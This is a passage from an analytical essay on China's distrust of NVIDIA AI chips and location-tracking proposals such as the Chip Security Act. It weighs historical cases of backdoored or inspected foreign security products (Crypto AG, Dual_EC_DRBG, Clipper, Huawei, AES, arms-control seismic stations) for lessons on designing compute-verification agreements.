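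The regulator gave its reasons in a short public notice. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and positioning functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, it told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting material. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) also reported that the meeting covered both American plans for location tracking and alleged risks in the H20.

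The regulator published no suspicious code, circuit or intercepted signal. The H20 predated the Chip Security Act, which had not become law, so the lawmakers' plans were weak evidence of a backdoor in that chip, though better evidence of what the American government might later demand of NVIDIA. A buyer that expects to use a chip for years and depend on its vendor for updates has reason to care about future demands as well as existing backdoors.

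State media went further than the regulator. On 1 August *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how anyone could trust NVIDIA and called for convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, claimed that a hardware backdoor could let NVIDIA shut chips down remotely. It also said that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and that Chinese consumers could choose not to buy it. Performance and energy use are unrelated to backdoors, so the post was partly an argument for buying other products.

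NVIDIA immediately denied the charge, saying that its chips had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial that also covered kill switches and spyware. He argued against building such functions in future, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company called them permanent flaws and a gift to hackers. The denial was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. Reber accepted optional software that the owner controls, such as phone-finding features, but rejected hardware controls that the owner cannot remove.

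In Bloomberg's report on location trackers, published the same day, a senior American official confirmed that the government was discussing possible changes to chips' software or hardware. NVIDIA could vouch for the chips it had already designed, but it could not promise that its government would not order different ones. Even its assurance about existing chips was difficult to prove, because the commentary in *People's Daily* was in effect asking the company to show that something was absent from them.

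American industry also objected to tracking. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* lists higher costs, new openings for hackers and the risk that other countries would impose reciprocal requirements. A treaty negotiator would see reciprocal requirements differently, since arms control agreements normally provide for reciprocal monitoring.

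### Limits on buying H20 and H200 chips

Chinese authorities soon began putting pressure on buyers. On 12 August 2025, Bloomberg reported that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government and national security work. Reuters reported that officials had also asked companies why they needed it when they could buy Chinese chips.

In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip NVIDIA had made for China. The newspaper said officials had concluded that Chinese processors now matched the NVIDIA models that American rules allowed into the country. Reuters reported in November that new state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and that projects still at an early stage had to remove foreign ones. That rule covered foreign AI chips in general,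 whether or not anyone had accused their makers of installing backdoors.

The H200 was a harder choice for Beijing because it was far more powerful than the H20. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chip was not permitted. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, mainly for large internet companies.

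By late 2026 the American side was also limiting chip sales to China. The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* reports in *Congress Moves Towards Tightening Restrictions on AI Chip Sales to China* (2026) that NVIDIA had stopped its licensed H200 sales and told investors to expect no revenue from China. The company had still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. NVIDIA's falling sales in China are a poor measure of Chinese distrust, because American export rules and the company's own decisions also reduced them.

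### Fleet Intelligence and the dispute over feasibility

While NVIDIA was trying to reassure Chinese buyers, it was also developing software that could reveal a chip's location. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard, describes private demonstrations of an optional update that would use the chip's confidential computing functions and signal delays. NVIDIA announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and said it was meant to let customers monitor the performance of their own chips across several data centres.

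NVIDIA announced that customers would install the software themselves, that the program on their machines would be open source, and that it could only read data. It repeated that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. The design fitted the distinction that Reber had drawn in August, and suspicious customers can examine an open program more easily. However, the program's readings depended on the chip and its firmware, which remained closed.

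On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They must use the tool to prove where their chips are, and NVIDIA will appoint a head of compliance who reports to its chief executive and board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). An earlier report claimed that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The software can track processors for audits by the US government, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

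Within a year, NVIDIA had begun requiring some foreign customers to use a tool it had presented as optional, and the tool's readings could be useful to the American government. NVIDIA did this by changing its terms, without adding a hidden circuit or breaking its promise about backdoors. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a vendor's description of a tool at release is a poor guide to how the vendor or its government will use it later. The parties to a treaty would have to set the permitted uses in the agreement itself.

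In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act, telling Congress that its mandatory tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster gave a different account in a 12 November interview with *MIT Technology Review*. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the article, he said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do what the bill required, but had never put this in writing.

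Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Still, other evidence supports his account. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres for security. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the bill, refers to working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100 and quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop."

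Each argument that chip tracking is feasible also makes the Chinese regulator's worry more plausible. In July 2025 the regulator cited American experts' statements that the tracking technology was mature, and by late 2026 NVIDIA was requiring some customers to use a version of it. This shows that the regulator was right to treat tracking as a realistic prospect, though it does not confirm the allegation that the H20 contained a backdoor.

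### The Act in the defence bill

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese government objected to all three measures over trade. The objection therefore reveals little about Beijing's view of location checks in particular.

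*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. Support for the chip measures then grew because of a scandal. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post for 11 days in November after admitting to a relationship with a woman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Lawmakers and campaigners quoted in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) thought the scandal improved the bills' chances. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

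Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the inclusion of all three bills on 3 December. According to *Al-Eqtisadiah*, his was the last consent needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. The newspaper reports that the bills had changed only slightly and that negotiators expected to release the whole package that week. The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but was not yet binding, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that the president may have to bargain with Congress over the restrictions.

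The version in the package would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop American companies from selling China chips as advanced as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in other countries. The third, the MATCH Act, would limit sales and servicing of the machines that make chips. China would therefore face location checks and a ban on the best chips together. If a treaty negotiator later proposed similar checks as a neutral way to build confidence, Chinese officials would already know them as part of an American effort to cut off China's access to advanced chips.

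### Whether a location check is a backdoor

The bill's supporters reply that China and NVIDIA have confused location checks with backdoors and kill switches, because a location check is public rather than hidden, reports only where a chip is, and cannot switch it off. The Center for AI Safety adds that the bill prescribes no particular technology and allows on-site audits, which would suit machines without an internet connection. The Center also argues that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would need little technical change.

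The supporters are right as a matter of definition, and their distinction is useful for treaty design. Two states could publish exactly what a location check transmits, restrict it to a single short message, and monitor the connection for anything else, none of which they could do with a hidden function. In its notice, the regulator also treated tracking and remote shutdown as separate technologies, though it raised both as backdoor risks.

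The distinction is less reassuring to a government that objects to the tracking itself, since the reports would help American officials find chips sent to China in breach of American rules. Foster's later plans also make it less certain that the checks will remain limited to location. According to Newsroom America, Foster intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. If those licences could expire or vendors could withhold them, the legislation would bring back the kill switch that the Chip Security Act left out.

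Supporters of location checks present them as modest because they need only a small addition to software that already sends telemetry to the outside. But a host that cannot inspect the firmware may conclude that the vendor might be able to add other reports just as easily. On-site audits avoid this problem, although they would bring foreign auditors into the building.

### Fear, industrial policy and bargaining

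China had several reasons to refuse American chips after July 2025, including distrust of their security functions. Its government also wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. And it was negotiating with Washington over tariffs and export controls, where restrictions on a prominent American company gave it something to concede.

Some of the record fits a security motive. The August 2025 guidance was strictest about government and national security work, where a hidden function would do the most damage. A government that only wanted to help Huawei would have had less reason to make that distinction. The regulator was also reacting to a real proposal from members of Congress, one of whom had openly expressed a wish to stop unlicensed chips from starting.

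Other decisions are easier to explain as industrial policy. China rejected the RTX Pro 6000D reportedly because Chinese chips had become good enough. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres guaranteed a market for domestic suppliers, though it would also have protected those sites from foreign backdoors.

National pride may also have contributed. In July 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The *Financial Times* later reported that Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and that the remarks helped prompt China's restrictions on the H20. An official who wanted to retaliate would have found an accusation about backdoors convenient whether or not it was true.

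The reported approval of H200 imports is the strongest evidence that fear is not the whole explanation. The regulator had accused the H200's vendor six months earlier and had published no technical finding that cleared its products. Beijing still let large companies import several hundred thousand of the chips. It may have judged the risk tolerable in commercial data centres, or it may never have thought the risk very large. Either way, it was apparently willing to accept some unverifiable American hardware when the benefit was great enough.

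Chinese companies wanted the chips throughout. In September 2025 Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted to buy from NVIDIA even though officials discouraged it. In December it reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged to senators a year later that smugglers were still bringing computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Chinese AI companies also rented American chips in foreign data centres, so lawmakers wanted to restrict remote access.

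This demand shows that the companies either doubted the accusations or thought the chips worth the risk. It is weaker evidence of how the Chinese state would treat a treaty mechanism. A company loses time and money if its rented chips stop working, but a state has to consider the possibility of thousands of chips across the country failing in a crisis. The H200s the companies were ordering also had no compulsory location check. Nobody has offered them the same chip with and without one, so we can't tell from their orders how much they would give up to avoid it.

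China's refusals are weak evidence of how it would answer a reciprocal offer. The Chip Security Act would keep chips out of China, whereas a treaty mechanism would let China check American data centres too. China might still reject such a mechanism, especially if an American company controlled the keys, but it would then give up the chance to make those checks, which the Act does not offer.

### China's own standard for trusted computing

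An older case, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), helps to separate distrust from the trade conflict of 2025. A TPM is a small security component that stores cryptographic keys in a computer and records the software the computer starts. It can sign that record so that someone elsewhere can check it, much as an NVIDIA chip signs an attestation report. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body in which American companies such as Intel, Microsoft and IBM had a leading role, developed the standard in the early 2000s.

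China did not adopt the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Rules from 1999 already put commercial encryption products under state control and restricted foreign ones. In 2007 China's cryptography authority published a specification for a domestic alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which used encryption methods that China had chosen. Foreign manufacturers often disabled the TPM or left it out of computers for the Chinese market.

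China rejected the foreign component but built its own module, which also served as a root of trust, measured software and attested to the result. A later Chinese design, the Trusted Platform Control Module, starts before the computer's main processor and checks the first software that the processor will run. This gives a domestic component some control over a machine whose processor may come from abroad, although it cannot detect a malicious circuit inside that processor.

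Industrial policy also played a part, since a national standard creates business for Chinese suppliers. But China made the decision long before it had an AI chip industry to protect or an American bill on chip location to resist. This suggests a lasting preference for keeping keys and cryptography under Chinese control, which better trade relations would probably not change.

The two standards later moved closer together. TPM 2.0, a revision from the mid-2010s, let manufacturers choose among several encryption methods and included identifiers for the Chinese ones. Nationz, a Chinese company, makes TPM 2.0 chips. A module can thus follow an international specification, come from a Chinese manufacturer, and use Chinese methods to protect its keys. An inspector from another country would then have the opposite problem of relying on a root of trust made by the host's own industry.

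## Security products from foreign suppliers that states refused, inspected or accepted

Governments bought cipher machines and telephone equipment from abroad, and adopted foreign encryption standards, long before anyone proposed location checks for AI chips. Pakistan reportedly had to consider American locks for its nuclear weapons. In some of these cases, later disclosures showed whether suspicion of the supplier was justified.

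### Crypto AG and Swiss neutrality

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, made machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. According to SecurityWeek, it supplied about 120 countries between the Second World War and the start of this century, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, quotes the *Washington Post*'s finding that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and rigged its devices so that they could easily break the codes.

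The customers had the machines in their own buildings for years, but this gave them little protection because a rigged cipher still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the fault. Finding it takes advanced mathematical skill, and a government with enough of that skill could have designed its own machines. Many buyers probably relied on Switzerland's neutrality instead of inspecting the machines.

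A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that the CIA was behind Crypto AG, and had later worked with the Americans to gather information from abroad (Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*). GPDel (2020), the parliamentary body that ran the inquiry, also criticised the current intelligence service for playing down the affair. Proposals to have neutral bodies verify AI chips carry a similar risk, because a neutral state's intelligence service may have its own reasons to cooperate with one of the parties.

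Switching suppliers may not have helped either. The intelligence researcher Erich Schmidt-Eenboom told reporters that the CIA had spent its profits buying rival firms, which gave Crypto a near-monopoly (SecurityWeek). More than a dozen countries still used its products when the story broke in 2020. But the *Washington Post* reported that the Soviet Union and China, two of the states Washington most wanted to spy on, were never customers because they suspected the company's ties to the West.

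### A random number standard with a secret key

Encryption relies on random numbers, since anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, a published method for generating them, uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result.

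At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of *s* × Q, and it derives its next secret number from *s* × P. Suppose that whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which P = *d* × Q. That person can recover *s* × Q from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and can then calculate:

*d* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*d* × Q) = *s* × P

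This reveals the generator's next secret number and therefore every later output. Users could read the method and check its arithmetic, but could not tell whether anyone knew *d*.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the Dual_EC_DRBG method and its constants. Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, describe how the agency avoided early scrutiny by first taking the method to an American standards body whose fees kept most universities out, and to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which admits only national standards bodies. ISO already had its own draft standard on random numbers, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. According to Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, the United States objected to the entire draft and sent a 153-page replacement that contained Dual_EC_DRBG. In 2005, ISO published a standard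 that included the method.

NIST, the US standards agency, nearly discovered the problem in October 2004, when its cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q came from. A colleague on the project replied that Q was in essence the public counterpart of some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating Q and had forbidden him to discuss it in public. Kelsey later said he had not seen why this mattered. Kostyuk and Landau explain that NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the method and found none, but did not consider whether someone could have. NIST approved the method in 2006.

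Two Microsoft researchers described the possible backdoor at a conference in August 2007. Schneier pointed out in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that users could protect themselves by generating their own constants, but guessed that most wouldn't bother. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers. Dozens of commercial software libraries came to include the method. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in one of them.

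Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the method contained a deliberate backdoor. NIST advised against using the method within days and withdrew it the following April. Bloomberg reported that in 2012 hackers linked to the Chinese government had changed the method's constants in network equipment from the American company Juniper, which had used the method at the Pentagon's request. The change would have let whoever chose the new constants use the backdoor. This supports NVIDIA's argument that built-in access helps hackers, and it suggests that the country that builds a backdoor may also become its victim.

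The affair also reduced trust in products that were probably sound. Some cryptographers began to doubt other curves that the NSA had generated for NIST in the 1990s, although the process was public and nobody has found a weakness in them. Standards groups considered replacing them. Some engineers were also wary of new curves proposed by Microsoft researchers because of the company's past behaviour, even though the design left no room for manipulation. A government that had once caught a supplier cheating might similarly reject a sound verification device.

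### The Clipper chip and Pakistan's weapon locks

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications, and said openly that it wanted access to them. Government agencies would keep a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, so that investigators could decrypt messages when the law allowed. The NSA had designed the cipher and classified it, so buyers could not examine it.

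When NIST asked for comments on making Clipper a federal standard, two of the 320 it received were favourable. It adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, but the chip never came into wide use. Kostyuk and Landau mention that some industries did not mind depositing keys but objected to American agencies holding them. A different keyholder might have won over some critics. It later emerged that NIST's own representatives had also objected, and that the NSA had overruled them.

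Most of those who rejected Clipper were Americans who could use other encryption products, so the case provides little direct evidence about foreign governments. It does show that people can reject a means of access even when it is announced openly. Supporters of chip location checks stress that the checks are public, but they could face the same difficulty.

Pakistan's case involved a foreign state and much higher stakes, but the evidence is thinner. The United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons after the attacks of September 2001. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that American officials had considered sharing permissive action links, locks that prevent a warhead from detonating without the right code. Washington decided against it, partly for legal reasons. According to the newspaper, the Pakistanis also suspected that American technology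 inside their warheads might contain a secret kill switch.

Pakistan never received a lock to take apart, so nobody can say whether its fear was justified. It accepted other American security equipment, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors, and its officials have said that Pakistan developed its own code locks. Pakistan evidently objected only to American equipment that could control whether its weapons worked. By that standard, a state might accept a foreign meter outside its data centre more readily than a foreign licensing function inside every chip.

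### Britain's inspection of Huawei

Britain spent a decade trying to make equipment from Huawei, a supplier it distrusted, safe enough to use. British telephone companies had bought heavily from Huawei, so in November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the security clearance that Britain requires for regular access to classified information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products they examined.

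An oversight board reported on the centre's work every year from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was its deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the code that programmers write, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files that a compiler makes from source code. Reading harmless source code would tell the inspectors little if Huawei had built the installed binaries from something else. They therefore tried to compile the code themselves and check that the result was equivalent to the version Huawei had released, a test known as binary equivalence. Reproducible builds would allow the same check on a chip's firmware.

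A first attempt to match Huawei's source code to its products failed in 2011 because the company's headquarters had sent only part of the code, and Huawei did not promise all of it until December 2016. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes a single success, with a broadband product, but no British operator could install the version that the centre had matched. The board attributed the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. The build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, some tools could produce different results from the same code, and inspectors could not easily recreate many of the set-ups.

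By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. But Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five came from one global product line. The board had seen no evidence of this, so it could not rely on inspections in other countries.

The board's conclusions became more cautious over time. In its *2016 Annual Report* it advised that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". In its report on 2017–18 it could provide "only limited assurance" of this, and it used much the same words in 2019 and 2020. The inspectors had not found a backdoor in the meantime, but what they had learned about how Huawei made its products made them less confident.

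Inspectors found several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in Huawei's products in 2018 alone, including elementary mistakes such as default passwords. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state was behind the defects, but carelessness can be hard to tell from sabotage. While repairing one serious flaw, Huawei added a command that switched off the product's additional defences. The NCSC blamed poor security awareness and repair processes, but a more suspicious inspector might have called the command a backdoor.

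In its 2019 report, the board said that the known defects were not the result of state interference, and that it could not be confident that the inspected code was the code running in British networks. Huawei (2019) announced that the report had confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, which was a stronger claim than the board had made.

Inspection also gave Britain knowledge it could have used against Huawei's other customers. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national importance it could delay giving Huawei the details, as it did in 2019. If Chinese inspectors examined American chips under a treaty, Washington would have to consider that they might find weaknesses and exploit them elsewhere before NVIDIA could fix them.

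In January 2020 the British government decided to let operators keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, with the centre's work as one of the conditions. It reversed that decision in July, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year (IT World Canada) and requiring them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

American export controls had changed in between. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* explains that the NCSC feared the new rules would leave it and the centre unable to provide sufficient assurance for some products. Huawei had already begun to replace American components, and the centre expected the new hardware to take much more effort to examine. The American government had also been urging its allies to exclude Huawei, so the technical reason may not have been the only one.

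Britain's experience partly supports both sides of the argument about unilateral mechanisms. For years Britain used equipment from a supplier it distrusted, and inspection helped make this possible. But the inspectors needed continuous access and the supplier's cooperation, and much of their assurance depended on the product staying the same. They also had no way to test whether Beijing might one day order Huawei to help Chinese intelligence services, a question the board left aside. AI chips would be harder to inspect in one respect, because the centre worked mainly on software and researchers still can't reliably check the circuits of the most advanced chips.

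### How the United States adopted a Belgian cipher

The United States has accepted a foreign security design. In 1997 NIST began looking for a replacement for its Data Encryption Standard, whose keys were by then short enough for attackers to find by trying every possibility. Cryptographers had distrusted the standard since the 1970s, partly because the NSA had helped evaluate it in private. An internal NSA history later confirmed that the agency had pressed for shorter keys than IBM, the designer, wanted.

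NIST ran the search for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) as an open contest. It asked for comments on the rules before settling them, then invited designs from anywhere in the world. Of the 15 full entries, only one came from a solely American team. Cryptographers tried to break one another's ciphers and published the results, ruling out one entry almost as soon as its designers had presented it. NIST held one of the review meetings in Rome and published reports on each round.

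Participants in NIST's competition for a new encryption standard worried about what the NSA might do in secret. Few would have trusted a cipher entered by the agency, and if it had privately warned NIST of a secret weakness in another entry, NIST would have had to reject that entry without explaining why. The NSA did neither. NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgian researchers, and made it the American standard in 2001. Two years later the NSA approved it for classified information, provided that the agency had certified the equipment using it.

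That condition matters for any comparison with AI chips. The United States adopted a Belgian design and let American companies build the products. The Belgians kept no keys, issued no updates and could not switch anything off. A cipher is also short enough for an expert to study in full, unlike a chip with billions of transistors. The contest is therefore good evidence that a state will accept a foreign design it can study and build for itself, but it provides little evidence about whether a state would accept finished foreign hardware.

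Openness did not permanently win over every state. After the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, NIST began accepting proposals only in writing and acknowledging the NSA's role in any standard the agency helped design. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that NIST regained the trust of most of the international research community. Its later contest for ciphers that can resist quantum computers has also attracted wide support. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, published by the mobile industry trade body GSMA, lists Australia, Belgium and Canada among the countries working with NIST's algorithms.

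China is developing its own post-quantum cryptography standards. Experts cited in The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* attribute this to concern about American backdoors and a wider wish for self-reliance. Like the United States, however, China issued a worldwide call for proposals. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to the Next Generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program* set a submission period from October 2025 to June 2026 for two types of algorithm. Chen (2026), in *China likely to have standards for post-quantum cryptography in 3 years*, reports that one expert expects national standards by about 2029.

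An open process persuaded America's allies, but not its main rival, to rely on an American standards body. The distrust is mutual. Kostyuk and Landau think Chinese and Russian standards have little chance of international acceptance, because both governments use their legal systems for surveillance.

### What made buyers more or less willing

| Product | Supplier | What buyers could examine | Who controlled changes or keys | Alternatives | Outcome |
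|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG machines | Swiss firm, secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence | The machines | The company | Few, if the CIA bought up rivals | Some 120 countries bought them |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA, through standards bodies | The method, but not the origin of its constants | Users could choose new constants, but few were likely to | Other published generators | Widely installed, then withdrawn |
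| Clipper chip | US government | The chip, but not its secret cipher | US agencies held copies of the keys | Other encryption products | Largely refused |
| Locks for Pakistan's warheads | US government | Nothing, as none arrived | Unknown | Pakistan's own locks | Never supplied |
| Huawei network equipment | Chinese company | Source code, under British supervision | Huawei, with British checks | Nokia and Ericsson | Used for years, then removal from 5G |
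| AES | Belgian researchers, with NIST as referee | The whole design | Each manufacturer | 14 other entries | Adopted worldwide |

A supplier's neutrality was the least reliable safeguard. Crypto AG only appeared neutral, and the Belgian nationality of AES's designers mattered much less than the fact that anyone could try to break their cipher. Putting a factory or laboratory in a neutral country would be a weak reason to trust an AI verification device unless both sides could also examine the work done there.

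Openness helped most when suppliers also explained the reasons for each design choice. The full specification of Dual_EC_DRBG was public, but its users also needed to know how the NSA had chosen two of its constants. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid this problem by generating such constants together or by deriving them from a rule that leaves no room for choice.

AES and Huawei's equipment differed more in whether the supplier could change them after delivery than in how open they were to inspection. Britain had extensive access to Huawei's code but had to repeat its inspections for new versions, whereas nobody could quietly alter AES once manufacturers had built it into their products. An American AI chip with NVIDIA firmware would resemble Huawei's equipment in this respect, though China has no comparable centre for inspecting NVIDIA's code.

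Buyers with good alternatives could act on weak suspicions. Pakistan could build its own locks, and American companies could ignore Clipper. Britain had other suppliers too, but replacing installed equipment was expensive, which helps explain why it allowed a long period for removal. In the H20 dispute, China's domestic chips could replace only some of the American ones.

### The cases nobody knows about

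These cases are a poor guide to how often foreign products contain backdoors. Leaked or secret documents exposed both Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG, years after suspicions first arose. If those documents had stayed secret, Crypto AG might still be seen as an ordinary Swiss company, despite the suspicions. The record also omits backdoors that nobody has found, and the best-hidden ones are the most likely to be missing.

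The record also leaves out most of the products that caused no trouble. Governments routinely buy foreign computers, network equipment and security software, but historians and journalists mostly write about the purchases that led to scandals or disputes. A collection of famous cases therefore makes foreign products look more dangerous than they usually are.

Omitting undiscovered backdoors makes foreign products look safer than they are, while omitting products without backdoors makes them look less safe, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Ten exposed backdoors could be half of the 20 that exist or 1 percent of 1,000, and they could have occurred among a few hundred foreign products or many millions. Refusals do not help in estimating the rate, because a state that refuses a product usually never learns whether it was safe.

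## Arms control instruments built by one side and used on the other's territory

From the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out ways to use measuring instruments on each other's territory, including at nuclear test sites and missile factories. One side usually built the instrument alone. Unlike a buyer of cipher machines, the host could not switch to another supplier, but it had a say in how the instrument worked and normally expected to send its own inspectors abroad in return.

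### Seismic stations that the host could read

Seismometers can detect a large underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Small explosions, or ones muffled by a cavity, are much harder to detect from outside a large country. *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), the American weapons laboratory Sandia's account of its own work, states that monitoring a ban on all or nearly all tests would require stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, many of them inside the Soviet Union. Sandia had built a suitable station in less than 18 months in the late 1970s. It used about 150 watts and could run unattended for roughly a year on two tanks of propane.

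The United States, as inspector, had to consider that Soviet officials might alter the recordings to hide a test, while the Soviet Union had to consider that the station might transmit something other than ground movements. Encrypting the data would have hidden it from the host, so Sandia authenticated it without encrypting it. The station divided its recording into one-second blocks. For each block, it calculated a short authentication word from the data and a secret key, then sent the data and the word together. Soviet officials could read everything the seismometer recorded, but if they changed a block, they could not calculate the matching word without the key, and the American receiver would detect the mismatch.

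Sandia put the authentication circuits down the borehole, next to the seismometers. Any attempt to raise the assembly would destroy the keys, and a radiation shield prevented probing from outside. The station changed its key automatically and stored enough keys to last several years.

The host still had a reason for doubt, because an authentication word looks like a random number to anyone without the key. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, described two ways for the host to check such messages. In a system with a single secret key, the inspector could give the host each key after using it. The host could then confirm that the last message contained only the agreed data, but had to trust the inspector until the key arrived. A system with two keys avoids this delay, because one key creates the signature and another checks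 it. The host can hold the checking key from the start and examine every message before forwarding it, but cannot forge one.

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter by the computer scientist Ross Anderson, describes further precautions for seismic stations. A state might disown an embarrassing message by claiming that an official had defected with the signing key, so both sides had to seal the station before it generated its own key. To guard against hidden functions, designers proposed "cut and choose" procedures, in which one side would build several devices and the other would dismantle a sample.

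Sandia's stations never went into service on Soviet soil. In 1986 a private American environmental group installed seismometers near the Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but the Soviet government later made the scientists switch them off during its tests. A host may accept a foreign instrument and still refuse to let it collect the data the inspector most wants.

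The international network that now monitors for nuclear tests combines authentication with a physical check. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how equipment is locked and fitted with intrusion switches, and how analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. Since a large earthquake reaches many stations, a false recording from one is likely to stand out. No natural event affects every data centre at once, so AI inspectors would have to create comparable cross-checks.

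### How a valid signature can carry a hidden message

Simmons had discovered a flaw in this kind of system in 1978, when the United States was preparing to be the host. Simmons (1998) recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* that the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A sealed package in each silo would detect whether a missile was present and sign the result, which would go to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

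The Soviet Union needed signatures that the Americans could not forge, so it would build the cryptographic module itself. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the experts involved had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. Simmons saw that the Soviet module could hide extra information in its signatures. Ten bits would be enough to identify a silo, because they can distinguish 1,024 locations. The missiles' safety depended on concealing their locations, so even a leak that small would have ruined the scheme.

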